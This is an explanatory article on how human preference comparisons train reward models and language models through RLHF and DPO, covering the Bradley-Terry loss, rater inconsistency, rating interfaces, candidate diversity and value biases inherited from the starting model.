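# What AI models learn from human preference comparisons, and how far it carries beyond the people who made them

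## How comparisons become a score

Large language models first learn to predict the next word across an enormous amount of text. This makes them fluent at continuing documents, but they may continue a question with another question instead of an answer. Developers train them further to turn them into assistants that answer. Part of this training uses comparisons in which a person reads a prompt and two or more answers to it, then picks the best one. This procedure is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

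A *comparison* is one person's recorded choice of the better of two answers to the same prompt. The person who chooses is a *rater* (papers also use labeler or annotator), and the answers they choose from are the *candidate set*. Developers use many comparisons to turn an existing language model, the *starting model*, into a *reward model*, which takes any prompt and answer and returns a single number, the score. They then use the score to train the *policy*, the language model that writes the answers.

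### Why people compare answers

Human comparisons are useful when it is hard to write a rule for good answers that a computer could apply. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that has to clean a table or scramble an egg. A programmer would have to express "clean" as a formula over the robot's sensor readings, and a simple approximate formula often produces behaviour that scores well but satisfies nobody. Yet almost anyone can watch two attempts and point to the better one. The same applies to conversation. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), who trained an early assistant at the AI company Anthropic, expect human feedback to have its largest advantage where people have intuitions that are "easy to elicit but difficult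 to formalize and automate".

In many projects, raters also write some ideal answers themselves. But good demonstrations are slow and expensive to produce, and for qualities such as tone or creativity it is hard to name one correct response to copy (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). Raters could instead give each answer a mark. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*) tried this early on and found that people struggled to mark consistently, while in experiments on synthetic tasks comparisons were almost as useful as marks.

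Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, had people rate answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". They chose scores over rankings because one can convert scores into rankings later, but not the reverse, and because a slider captures how much better one answer is than another. They concede that scoring is more demanding and that two people may mean different things by a score of 70.

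Researchers developed the modern form of the method on simulated robots and video games before applying it to language. Christiano and colleagues scaled up earlier work on learning from preferences by having contractors watch pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and take three to five seconds to choose between them. With feedback on less than 1% of the system's interactions, and about an hour of human time, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip. Ziegler and colleagues applied the method to GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, using 5,000 human choices to train it to continue stories in a given style and 60,000 to train it to summarise. For *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) worked more closely with their raters and collected 64,832 comparisons of summaries. People preferred their 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to human-written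 ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) extended the method beyond a single task. Its InstructGPT models trained mostly on prompts that customers had typed into OpenAI's test page, and raters preferred the smallest of them to a GPT-3 more than a hundred times its size. Paul Christiano is an author of all four papers.

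### From choices to scores

OpenAI trained InstructGPT using the steps that became standard. It hired about 40 contractors, who wrote demonstration answers, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts paired with these answers. The fine-tuned model then wrote most of the answers that raters compared. For each prompt, a rater ranked between four and nine answers. A ranking of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four answers give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. The training set had 33,207 prompts, which gives between about 200,000 and 1.2 million pairs.

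Those pairs amount to far fewer than a million independent judgments, because each answer in a set of nine appears in eight pairs. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. They solved this by grouping all the pairs from each prompt into a single training item. This also saved computation, because the model processes each of the nine answers once, instead of processing 72 answers for 36 separate pairs.

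The reward model is a language model modified to return one number instead of words. Ouyang and colleagues made theirs from a supervised model with 6 billion parameters by removing the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into a choice of words. In the usual design, which Lambert sets out in code in *Reward Modeling*, a small added layer computes the number from the model's internal state at the last word-piece of the answer. This layer commonly starts with random values, so at first the numbers mean nothing. Training ties them to human choices through a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952.

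The Bradley-Terry model gives every item a hidden strength and makes the chance that one item beats another equal to its share of their combined strength. If the strength of an answer is e raised to the power of its score r, then for answers A and B to the same prompt:

```
P(A chosen over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B))
                   = 1 / (1 + e^-(r(A) - r(B)))
```

Suppose the reward model gives A a score of 1.2 and B a score of 0.2. Raising e to each score gives strengths of 3.32 and 1.22. A's strength divided by the total of 4.54 is 0.73, so the model predicts that a rater will pick A 73% of the time. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings gives the odds that one will beat the other.

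Training then needs a measure of how bad a prediction was. The standard loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the answer the rater chose:

```
loss = -ln P(chosen over rejected)
```

If the rater picked A, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31. If the rater picked B, it is −ln 0.27, or 1.31. If the two scores were equal, the loss would be 0.69 either way. Training adjusts the reward model's parameters to lower the average loss, which widens the gap between the scores where the rater agreed with the model and narrows or reverses it where the rater disagreed. Each comparison pushes on the gap with a strength equal to the probability the model had assigned to the other outcome, which here is 0.27 if the rater picked A and 0.73 if the rater picked B. The model therefore changes a lot after a confident mistake and very little after a comparison it already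 predicted with near certainty.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both, for 101.2 and 100.2, still gives 73% and the same two losses. Raters compare only answers to the same prompt, so the model learns only differences within a prompt, and the added constant can vary between prompts without changing any prediction. A poem that scores 1.2 is therefore not necessarily better than tax advice that scores 0.2. The zero point is a convention, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged 0.

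The formula is a fairly strong assumption about how people choose. When two scores differ by 5, it predicts that people will pick the higher-scored answer 99.3% of the time, and as the gap grows, the predicted chance of a mistake approaches zero. Christiano and colleagues added a 10% chance that the person answers at random, because people still make mistakes when the right choice is obvious. Later work on language models mostly leaves out this adjustment. When raters pick the best of more than two answers without ranking the rest, as in the experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, the denominator has one term for each answer.

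Trained reward models are commonly judged by *pairwise accuracy*, the share of comparisons in which the model scores the chosen answer higher. Guessing gets 50%. InstructGPT's reward models reached 72.4% on the raters whose choices they had trained on, and a little less on a group held out of training. These results are close to the rate at which the raters agreed with each other, which was only 72.6%.

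Accuracy doesn't measure the size of the gap between two answers' scores, but the next stage of training uses that gap. Bai and colleagues therefore also checked calibration, which is whether people prefer the higher-scored answer as often as the gap implies. Reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated, while those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness slightly underestimated how often people would prefer the higher-scored answer. Both results come from test data much like the training data.

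### From scores to behaviour

In the last step, the reward model replaces the raters. The policy, which is the model being trained, starts as a copy of the supervised model. It writes a complete answer to each prompt, and the reward model scores the answer without a person reading it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimisation then adjusts the policy in small steps to make high-scoring answers more likely.

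Left to itself, this process would push the policy towards any text with a high score, including text unlike anything a rater ever saw. The objective therefore carries a penalty. For a prompt x and an answer y, the policy maximises the average of

```
r(x, y) - β · ln( π(y|x) / π0(y|x) )
```

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes that answer, π0(y|x) is the probability that the original supervised model would have written it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the *KL divergence* (after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler), a measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the model it started as. Take β as 0.1 for illustration. An answer that the policy has made ten times as likely as before then carries a deduction of 0.1 × ln 10, or 0.23 points of score. Under the best possible policy for this objective, an answer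 that scores 0.23 above a rival has its odds against that rival multiplied by ten. A larger β makes the same difference in score count for less.

Stiennon and colleagues say the penalty keeps the policy from collapsing onto a single way of answering and keeps its outputs close to the kind the reward model was trained on. Ziegler and colleagues also relied on it to keep text coherent and on topic, because their raters judged only the style of a story's continuation. A good part of what their final model did well therefore came from the original model, not from the comparisons. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues also mixed in some ordinary next-word training, because the reinforcement step had lowered results on several public language benchmarks.

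Developers can repeat the cycle with fresh comparisons of the new policy's answers. Bai and colleagues did this roughly every week for about five weeks, so that the reward model was trained on answers like those it had to score.

Direct preference optimisation, which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, leaves out the separate reward model. The best policy for the objective above multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(r/β), then rescales the results so that they add up to one. Solving this equation for the score r gives β · ln(π/π0) plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. The constant cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula, so developers can put the policy's probabilities into the loss and train on the comparisons directly. The human data and the assumption about how people choose stay the same.

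The method is puzzling because people judge so few of the cases it has to handle. About 40 people supplied the rankings for InstructGPT's 33,207 prompts. The policy then practised on 31,144 customer prompts for which nobody had labelled anything, and later answered whatever users asked. In the style experiments of Ziegler and colleagues, the policy produced two million practice answers, 400 for each of the 5,000 human choices used to train the reward model. The method works only if the reward model has learned something that holds beyond the cases it was shown. It could have learned a fairly general sense of what makes an answer good, the taste of 40 contractors, or some surface feature that happened to go with the answers they liked. All of these could produce the same pairwise accuracy on similar prompts from the same raters. Ouyang and colleagues describe InstructGPT as aligned to the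 stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers, rather than to broader human values.

### How much human comparison is left

Training has changed a good deal since 2022, and developers now combine comparisons with other signals. For mathematics and code, they often use checkable rewards, where a program tests whether the answer matches the known solution or the code passes its tests. For other tasks, a language model can rate the answers, sometimes using a *rubric*, a written list of grading criteria. Lambert attributes the spread of AI raters to the cost of human preference data.

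Human comparisons are still used to train reward models. *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (Sodhi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a March post on OpenAI's alignment blog, calls reward models the predominant mechanism in RLHF and says they are trained on "millions of human preference judgments". It contrasts them with rubric-based AI judges, which developers check against only a small set of human preferences. The reward models studied include one trained on the choices of people similar to ChatGPT's general users, one on the choices of experts who know OpenAI's policies well, and one on human judgments of how web pages look. This is good evidence that a leading laboratory was still using several such models for research in 2026. It is weaker evidence of how much training relies on comparisons rather than rubrics or checkable rewards, since "millions" is a general description and the post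 gives no figure for the share of each in a released model's training.

Some openly published reward models rely on very little human labelling. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) gathered 40 million pairs from public collections and kept 26 million. Human raters took part only in the first stage, which yielded about one million pairs. They labelled a checked set under a strict protocol, using search engines and other tools, and language models labelled further pairs after seeing similar human-labelled examples. In the second stage, models did all the filtering and labelling. The resulting reward models used only the Bradley-Terry loss. The one built on Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, averaged 79.3 over seven benchmarks, compared with 70.4 for GPT-4o as a direct judge. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so the gap is weak evidence of how the judges of late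 2026 would do. But it does show that an old formula and a small amount of careful human labelling, extended by models, could still produce a strong scorer in 2025.

### Six sets of comparisons

Most of the evidence on how far learned scores apply beyond the people who made the comparisons comes from a handful of datasets, which differ in who those people were. Two matter besides those already mentioned. LMArena (2025) released votes from its public website, where people enter a prompt and choose between two replies. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, collected the Community Alignment dataset at Meta and deliberately gave people varied replies to choose from.

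| Dataset | Who chose | How many | On what |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues | About 40 screened contractors | Rankings for 33,207 training prompts | Four to nine answers to each prompt; customer and contractor prompts, over 96% English |
| Anthropic's helpful and harmless data, Bai and colleagues | Crowdworkers, mainly in the US | About 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness | Two replies at each turn of an open conversation |
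| PRISM, Kirk and colleagues | 1,500 people born in 75 countries | 68,371 scored answers in 8,011 conversations | Short answers from 21 models, often on values or controversies |
| LMArena, LMArena | Users of a public website | 140,000 votes, April to July 2025 | Users' own prompts in over 100 languages, slightly more than half in English |
| Skywork, Liu and colleagues | Mostly language models, guided by human labels | 26 million pairs kept out of 40 million | Public preference collections from over 40 sources |
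| Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues | 3,603 paid annotators in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India | 233,319 comparisons | Four answers to each prompt; 66% of comparisons not in English |

Headline counts can be misleading about how many people produced most of a dataset. Roughly 20 crowdworkers produced about 80% of the data that Bai and colleagues collected. Bai and colleagues deliberately kept the instructions loose, mostly letting the crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. In the harmlessness task, the crowdworkers picked the *worse* reply, so anyone training on those choices has to reverse them first.

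Several of the datasets record something other than a simple choice between two answers. InstructGPT's contractors ranked several answers to the same prompt, and Community Alignment's annotators picked one answer out of four. PRISM holds slider scores, which researchers convert into comparisons when they need them. LMArena lets people declare a tie or call both replies bad, and mainly uses the votes to rank models on a public leaderboard. Like a reward model's scores, the leaderboard's scores have no natural zero, so LMArena fixes one older model, Mixtral 8x7B, at 1,114 points. Skywork needs the most care as evidence about people because other models made most of the choices in it, though a reward model trained on it may still predict human choices well.

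## What a recorded choice does and does not contain

Liu and colleagues describe a comparison from PRISM in which models were asked who the South African president is. One model gave only a name, Jacob Zuma. Another said it was Cyril Ramaphosa as of its last update and advised checking a current source. The rater preferred the answer naming Ramaphosa, who was president at the time.

The rater may have chosen the correct answer for some reason other than its being correct. It was also longer, more polite and more cautious, and somebody who knew nothing about South Africa could have picked it for any of those reasons. The training record holds only the prompt, the two answers and which one won, so it gives at most one bit of information about the rater. It doesn't show why the rater chose that answer, how strongly they preferred it or whether either answer was any good. How much more a developer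 can work out from many such records depends on who was choosing, what they had been told to look for, what responses the interface allowed and which answers they saw.

### The rater

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that many of the responses developers collect for RLHF are not preferences at all. They start from an old finding in survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers, which suggested that many of them had no stable opinion and had answered anyway. Ghafouri and colleagues sort raters' responses into four kinds:

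- A *non-attitude* comes from someone who has no preference about the matter and responds because the task demands it. One PRISM rater scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.
- A *constructed preference* is one that the rater puts together on the spot from whatever stands out at that moment. A rater gave 87 and 54 to the same neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which one can read as balanced or as evasive.
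- A *measurement artefact* comes from a failure of the task. One model simply repeated the user's question, and a rater scored this at 1 and at 47, probably without reading it properly the second time.
- A *genuine preference* reflects a real taste or value, although the person may not have fully settled it.

They would discard or downweight non-attitudes, collect constructed preferences more carefully, repair the tasks that produce artefacts, and train on the genuine preferences.

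To see how common inconsistency is, they searched two datasets, PRISM and PluriHarms, for near-duplicate items that the same person had scored. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were on a scale from 0 to 100. They counted a pair as inconsistent if its two scores differed by 15 points or more, and found 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683 in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 out of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%).

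Both figures probably overstate how often people contradict themselves. The PRISM search matched prompts. In 135 of the 136 inconsistent pairs the prompts were identical, but in only 65 were the answers identical too. In the rest, the answers differed at least slightly, so the rater could reasonably score them differently. An appendix reports a far higher rate at the same similarity threshold, 54.9% of 43,933 pairs. But PRISM's raters scored up to four answers to each opening prompt, so most of those pairs are very likely different answers to the same prompt, which makes them poor evidence of inconsistency.

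The strictest test kept only pairs with the same prompt, the same answer and the same model. That left 44 pairs, whose two scores differed by 35 points on average. Ghafouri and colleagues treat these as ratings from separate occasions, but some of them may not be. After the opening turn, PRISM showed people two new answers from a single model at every turn, as Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) explain in *PRISM-X*, a follow-up with 530 of the original participants. A model can easily produce the same short reply twice, so some of the 44 pairs may have been identical answers shown on one screen. Someone who scored those answers differently may just have felt that they were expected to give two different scores.

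Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 inconsistent cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artefacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. They selected only inconsistent cases, so these counts are not shares of all ratings. The sorting also depends heavily on the coder's judgment. A greeting counts as a non-attitude because the coder could not think of any preference a person might have about it. The finding that all 18 inconsistencies on generic exchanges were non-attitudes is therefore close to a restatement of the rule.

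The PluriHarms figure has a similar weakness. It rests on seven pairs of prompts, and Ghafouri and colleagues judged only three to be equivalent. In the other four, one prompt is a request for something worse, so the scores should differ. On the three equivalent pairs, a person's two scores were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time and more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. This is a fairer measure than 35.7%, though a single researcher decided which prompts were equivalent. Even on these pairs, one person gave the maximum harm score to a request for ways to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and zero to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

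#### Does the noise average out?

The standard reply is that random error disappears in a large enough dataset, and the arithmetic supports this when the errors really are random. In the earlier example, two answers have scores that differ by 1, and the better one is chosen 73% of the time. If a fifth of all choices are reversed at random, it is chosen 64% of the time, and the reward model learns a gap of about 0.57. The gap shrinks, but the answers keep their order as long as fewer than half the choices are reversed, and more data makes the estimate more precise.

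Errors that lean in one direction do not cancel like this, and Ghafouri and colleagues answer that the inconsistency they found leans towards permissive judgments. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average. In simulated panels of five raters, a realistic number for a labelling project, filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. But according to the paper's appendix, keeping only the *inconsistent* half also flipped 11 prompts, compared with 17 for the consistent half. Some of these prompts were probably close calls that almost any change of panel could flip.

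A bigger problem with this answer is that it uses "inconsistent" in a different sense. For this part of the analysis, Ghafouri and colleagues compared the variance of each rater's scores for all the different prompts on one theme, such as privacy or self-harm, with the variance of random sets of the same rater's scores. Nobody rated anything twice. Variance is high for a rater who gives low scores to mild privacy questions and high scores to serious ones, as it is for a rater who answers at random. It is almost zero for a rater who scores nearly everything on a theme close to 100. Strict raters may therefore look consistent partly because of how the measure works.

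The equivalent prompts offer a cleaner test. Two of them ask how to reverse-engineer an app, one on behalf of a security researcher and one from a student of penetration testing. For this pair, 22.2% of raters gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the averages were 48.2 and 49.3, so the individual swings nearly cancelled out. For the two reactor prompts, the share of large swings was similar, at 24.2%, but the averages were 79.6 and 64.7. Adding more raters would not remove that gap. Either the wording moved people in a shared direction, or they saw a real difference between the requests that the researcher did not. The share of inconsistent raters therefore did not indicate whether averaging would cancel out their swings.

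It is unknown whether any of this matters for a trained model. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters would improve a reward model. Choosing better raters in advance would also be hard, because age, education, politics and psychological measures predicted almost none of the variation in raters' inconsistency ratios.

#### Asking for the same choice twice

These are all scores on a scale, while RLHF mostly uses choices. A person whose scores drift up by 20 points over an afternoon can still rank the same answer first every time. Ghafouri and colleagues also accept that choosing between two concrete answers is sometimes a more direct task.

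There is little direct evidence on whether people make the same choice twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, one written with access to personal details about them and one without. Three days later, ten participants judged 75 of the same pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 68.0% of cases. With so few people, the true figure could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. The scale also included "about the same", so some of the mismatches may be ties rather than reversals.

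A repeat rate of 68% can occur even when people have a clear favourite in every pair, if they pick it 80% of the time. Someone who picks their favourite with probability p each time makes the same choice twice with probability p² + (1−p)², which is 0.68 when p is 0.8. The same rate could also come from a mixture of pairs where people always choose the same way and pairs where they choose at random. Most datasets record only one choice per pair, so they can't be used to tell these two cases apart.

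People also seem only weakly committed to the choices they make. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people choose between pairs of AI answers and then explain each choice on a second page. In four trials per person, that page presented the rejected answer as the one they had picked. They did not notice in 91% of the 200 swapped trials. One person had chosen an answer that explained the name "morning star" through the planet Venus. That person then praised the swapped-in answer, which wrongly calls Lucifer itself a planet, as specific and accurate. This experiment is a good reason to be careful with the written explanations that some datasets collect alongside the choices. It does not show that the recorded labels are wrong, because real labelling projects do not swap people's choices.

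People's general statements about what they want look much steadier. In the PRISM-X study, Kirk and colleagues showed participants what they had written two years earlier about how an AI should behave, and 92.0% agreed that it still reflected their preferences. Wu's result is a reason to discount this somewhat, because people readily endorse text presented to them as their own. Even a stable general view may be hard to infer from a handful of choices. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reports that PRISM raters differed in stable ways in how much weight they gave to particular features of an answer, but that estimates for any one person from a short history were poorly reproducible.

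### The instructions

Raters need some idea of what "better" means, and the instructions supply part of it. Bai and colleagues mostly let their crowdworkers decide. Lambert says in *Lecture 8* that in commercial projects, the laboratory and its data vendor agree on detailed instructions for every task, which outsiders normally don't see. The InstructGPT instructions are an exception. OpenAI published them in 2022 and later deleted them, but Lambert has put a recovered copy online. They contained pages of guidance on how to rank answers for being helpful, truthful and harmless.

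Disagreement between raters is hard to interpret without the instructions they were given. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another comforting, and a third practical. As Ghafouri and colleagues point out, a rater who always takes it to mean informative will pass any test of consistency, because the preference is real and stable, even though it is about something other than what the developer meant to ask. Clearer instructions could remove disagreement of this kind, but in the data it looks the same as a difference in taste.

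In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested how far people's choices can be steered without changing what they want. Participants compared short clips of a vehicle moving over a grid, where each move lost a point, each coin earned one and reaching the goal earned 50. A clip can be better because the vehicle collected more points, or because the driver made better decisions, such as heading straight for a goal that was still some way off. When the experimenters trained people to use one of these standards, or displayed the relevant calculation next to each clip, choices moved close to that standard, whichever one it was. Rewording the question alone had a clear effect for only some standards in some settings. When people in a follow-up had to apply their training to a new task, they no longer conformed to one of the standards,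 perhaps because the procedure was tiring. The experiments changed people's choices even though the coins and the goal kept the same value throughout, but the size of these effects may not carry over to chat, which has no such points.

Raters' choices also depend on what they think the choices will be used for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues in which people who believed they were training a system changed their answers, sometimes overriding their own judgment to teach it a norm they approved of. A comparison may therefore reflect what the rater wants a machine to learn rather than which answer they would prefer to receive.

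### The interface

The same opinion can be recorded in several forms, depending on the rating options. Lambert contrasts a five-point scale with "tie" in the middle, as on LMArena, with the eight-point scale that Anthropic used for its early assistant. The eight-point scale has no midpoint, so raters must favor one answer. Other products offer only a thumbs up or down on a single answer. Whatever the scale, almost everyone then reduces the rating to a chosen and a rejected answer before training.

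This reduction discards useful information. In the *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* data, 148 of the 821 usable judgments, or 18%, were ties. A scale without a middle option would have recorded all of them as preferences. The strength of a preference also predicted whether it would last. When people had first called an answer "much better", they preferred it again three days later in 73.9% of cases, compared with 58.6% for "slightly better". The researchers therefore tested their models only on the clear preferences. An ordinary training set gives strong and slight preferences the same label, and the loss weights them equally.

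Mistakes on close pairs may also be the most harmful. Wu trained reward models on Anthropic's comparisons with 30% of the labels deliberately reversed. In both architectures tested, reversing the pairs with the widest score gaps left the learned signal largely intact, while reversing those with the narrowest gaps nearly destroyed it. Wu's explanation is that reward models learn disproportionately from close pairs. If so, the comparisons that matter most for training are those people are least able to judge the same way again.

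Even within one sitting, the method of asking changes the result. Participants in the PRISM-X study talked to four models at once, then ranked them and rated each on a slider. The highest-rated model was also ranked first in 68.8% of trials. Guessing would give 25%, so the two methods clearly measure something in common, but they produced different winners in almost a third of trials. Behaviour was an even weaker guide to stated preference, since the model that a person wrote to first, or wrote to most, was their stated favourite only about 30% to 39% of the time. A company that learns from its users' behaviour may therefore learn something rather different from one that asks them to choose.

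### The candidate set

Raters can only choose among the answers they are given. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with a user who writes, "I'm struggling with a loss." One possible reply is to wish the person strength from the love and support of their faith, and another is to remind them that healing takes time. Religious and secular users may well want different replies here. Comparisons could reveal this, but only if both kinds of reply are among the candidates. If the model that writes the candidates only produces secular replies, the raters' choices can't show that some users would prefer a religious one.

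Because the Bradley-Terry formula depends only on score differences, the consequence is exact. Suppose for simplicity that a score has two ingredients, how clear an answer is, with weight a, and how religious it is, with weight w:

```
r(A) - r(B) = a · (clarity of A - clarity of B)
            + w · (religiousness of A - religiousness of B)
```

When both answers are equally secular, the second bracket is zero and w drops out. Two reward models that differ only in w, one favoring religious answers and the other penalizing them, then predict the same choices and have the same loss. Even a million such comparisons by perfectly consistent, devout raters would provide no information about w. Unlike noise, this gap can't be reduced by collecting more of the same data or finding better raters.

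How often this happens depends on how varied the candidate answers are. Zhang and colleagues compared that variety with the variety of human preferences. The polling company YouGov recruited 15,000 people for the study, in nationally representative samples from the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or writing help, with four answers to each. One was a standard answer from Meta's Llama 3.3 model. The researchers selected the other three to differ in values, with one at each end of a dimension and one in between. They focused on two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional and religious values to secular-rational ones, and the other runs from "survival" values, meaning economic and physical security, to self-expression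 and personal autonomy.

In every country, people's scores varied widely on both dimensions, but when the 21 language models answered the same prompts in English, almost all their scores fell in the corner that is both secular-rational and self-expressive. Only 41% of the human preference scores fell there. The bias was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

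The 41% figure describes where people stand among answers chosen to differ in values, because the main analysis left out every case in which a person picked the standard Llama answer. It doesn't measure how many people would be unhappy with an ordinary reply. A GPT-4o judge placed the models' answers on the two dimensions, and it agreed with the researchers' labels 80% to 91% of the time. Neither the excluded cases nor the judge's errors do much to explain why models cluster so tightly while people do not.

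The range of answers in a set of four candidates matters for collecting comparisons. Zhang and colleagues report that in 60% to 80% of cases, four samples from a model did not include a single traditional or survival-oriented answer. Averaged across models, 85% of sets had no traditional answer and 70% had no survival-oriented one. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes the choice of each word more random, is the usual way to get more variety, but it did not reliably help because different words can express the same values.

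Asking for variety did help. Instead of drawing four independent samples, Zhang and colleagues told one model to write four answers together that "represent diverse values", without naming any. The share of sets with at least one traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with at least one survival-oriented answer rose from 30% to 53%. The models could evidently already write such answers, but rarely did so by default.

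To test whether this changes what training can learn, the researchers used PRISM's prompts to build three sets of candidates: independent samples from one Llama model, the original PRISM answers from 21 models, and deliberately varied answers from the same Llama model. The GPT-4o judge then labelled each comparison as a person devoted to one particular value would, and the researchers fine-tuned models on the labels. With either set of independently sampled answers, the fine-tuned models expressed the target value more strongly than the original model only about half the time, no better than chance. With the deliberately varied answers, they did so about 70% to 90% of the time, so asking one model for variety was more useful than sampling 21 models independently.

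No human made these choices, and the judge that made them also graded the results, so the experiment cannot show how well a model would learn from real people with mixed and wavering preferences. It does isolate the effect of varying the candidate replies, because all three conditions used the same labelling rule. The varied sets made even secular-rational and self-expressive preferences easier to learn, though the models already favoured them. A rater who prefers secular replies can show that preference only when one of the candidates is religious.

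## What the starting model brings before any comparison is seen

Raters who compare only secular replies provide no information about religious ones, but a reward model trained on their choices will still score a religious reply. In the example with two ingredients, the weight on religiousness stays at the value it had before training because no comparison changes it. A reward model begins as a language model, so that value depends on which language model the developer picked.

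### Why a few thousand comparisons go a long way

The starting model is also why the method can work with so little human data. A comparison supplies at most one bit of information, while a reward model has billions of parameters. InstructGPT's 33,207 rankings could not have taught a network to read English, let alone recognise an insult. The language model could already do both, because predicting the next word across so much text requires a grasp of grammar, topic, tone and much of what people find offensive.

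The usual design makes this knowledge easy to use. The added layer computes the score as a weighted sum of the numbers h that make up the model's internal state at the end of the answer:

```
score = w1·h1 + w2·h2 + ... + wn·hn
```

A mid-sized model has a few thousand of these numbers. If one combination of them already tracks politeness and another tracks relevance, training can predict much of what raters prefer just by finding how much weight to give each combination. On this view, comparisons mostly reweight features the starting model already has.

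A fair amount of indirect evidence supports this. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) placed 14 invented conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's text. None of the conversations showed the assistant refusing a dangerous request, yet the models often avoided harmful behaviour. They had evidently learned something about harm from ordinary text.

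In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) trained 40 different chat models on the same roughly 7,000 human preferences. They then tested the models on RewardBench, which contains about 3,000 pairs of answers in which one is known to be better. The best alternatives of similar size beat Llama 3 models, the most common starting point at the time, by 3% to 14%.

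The effect was larger between versions of a single model. Ahrabian and colleagues trained reward models from two versions of Llama 3.1 8B. The reward model scored 72.9 when they started from the version with only next-word training, and 84.2 when they started from one that had also learned from example answers. The scores were close on ordinary chat (93.9 and 95.3) but far apart on safety (64.7 and 84.9). Further rounds of preference training on the starting model lowered the result by 3% to 5%.

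*WorldPM* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models on votes from public forums. A model trained only on votes from the mathematics board of Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, predicted people's choices between chatbot replies 62.9% of the time. A model trained on votes from the whole of Stack Exchange did so 62.8% of the time. Votes on mathematics answers contain nothing about travel tips or condolences, so the first model probably drew on a broader sense of a good answer that it already had. But 62.9% is not far above guessing, and a simple preference for longer answers could carry over between topics just as well.

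These experiments show that the same comparisons produce quite different reward models from different starting points. They don't include measurements inside the network, so they don't show whether training reweights features the starting model already had or builds new ones. Reward model training usually changes parameters throughout the network, so it could do both. A direct test would freeze the starting model and train only the weights in the added layer.

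### Love and freedom

The differences extend to values. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) posed the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had reward models score every token in their vocabularies as the answer. Tokens are the words and word-pieces that a model reads and writes, including emoji, scraps of computer code and blank space. Llama 3 has about 128,000 of them and Gemma 2, a family of models from Google, has about 256,000, more than a person could score. This *exhaustive token search* ranks every possible one-token answer, so it can't miss a high-scoring one by chance.

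The researchers applied it to ten highly ranked open reward models, six built on Llama 3 models and four on Gemma 2. The choice of starting model accounted for just over a quarter of the variance among the rankings. One developer had built reward models on both families using the same preference data. The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variants of "Love", and the Llama version to variants of "Freedom".

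To find out whether this was part of a wider pattern, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, used a dictionary that psychologists had compiled for two broad dimensions of value. *Agency* covers pursuing one's own goals and includes words such as "success", "ability" and "freedom". *Communion* covers relationships with others and includes words such as "love", "family" and "friendship". Scoring a whole vocabulary takes a lot of computation, so for this part they scored 263 words from the dictionary as answers to 54 questions. Half of the questions asked for the best thing and half for the worst, in slightly different wordings such as "the greatest thing of all time" or "the most bad thing in the world".

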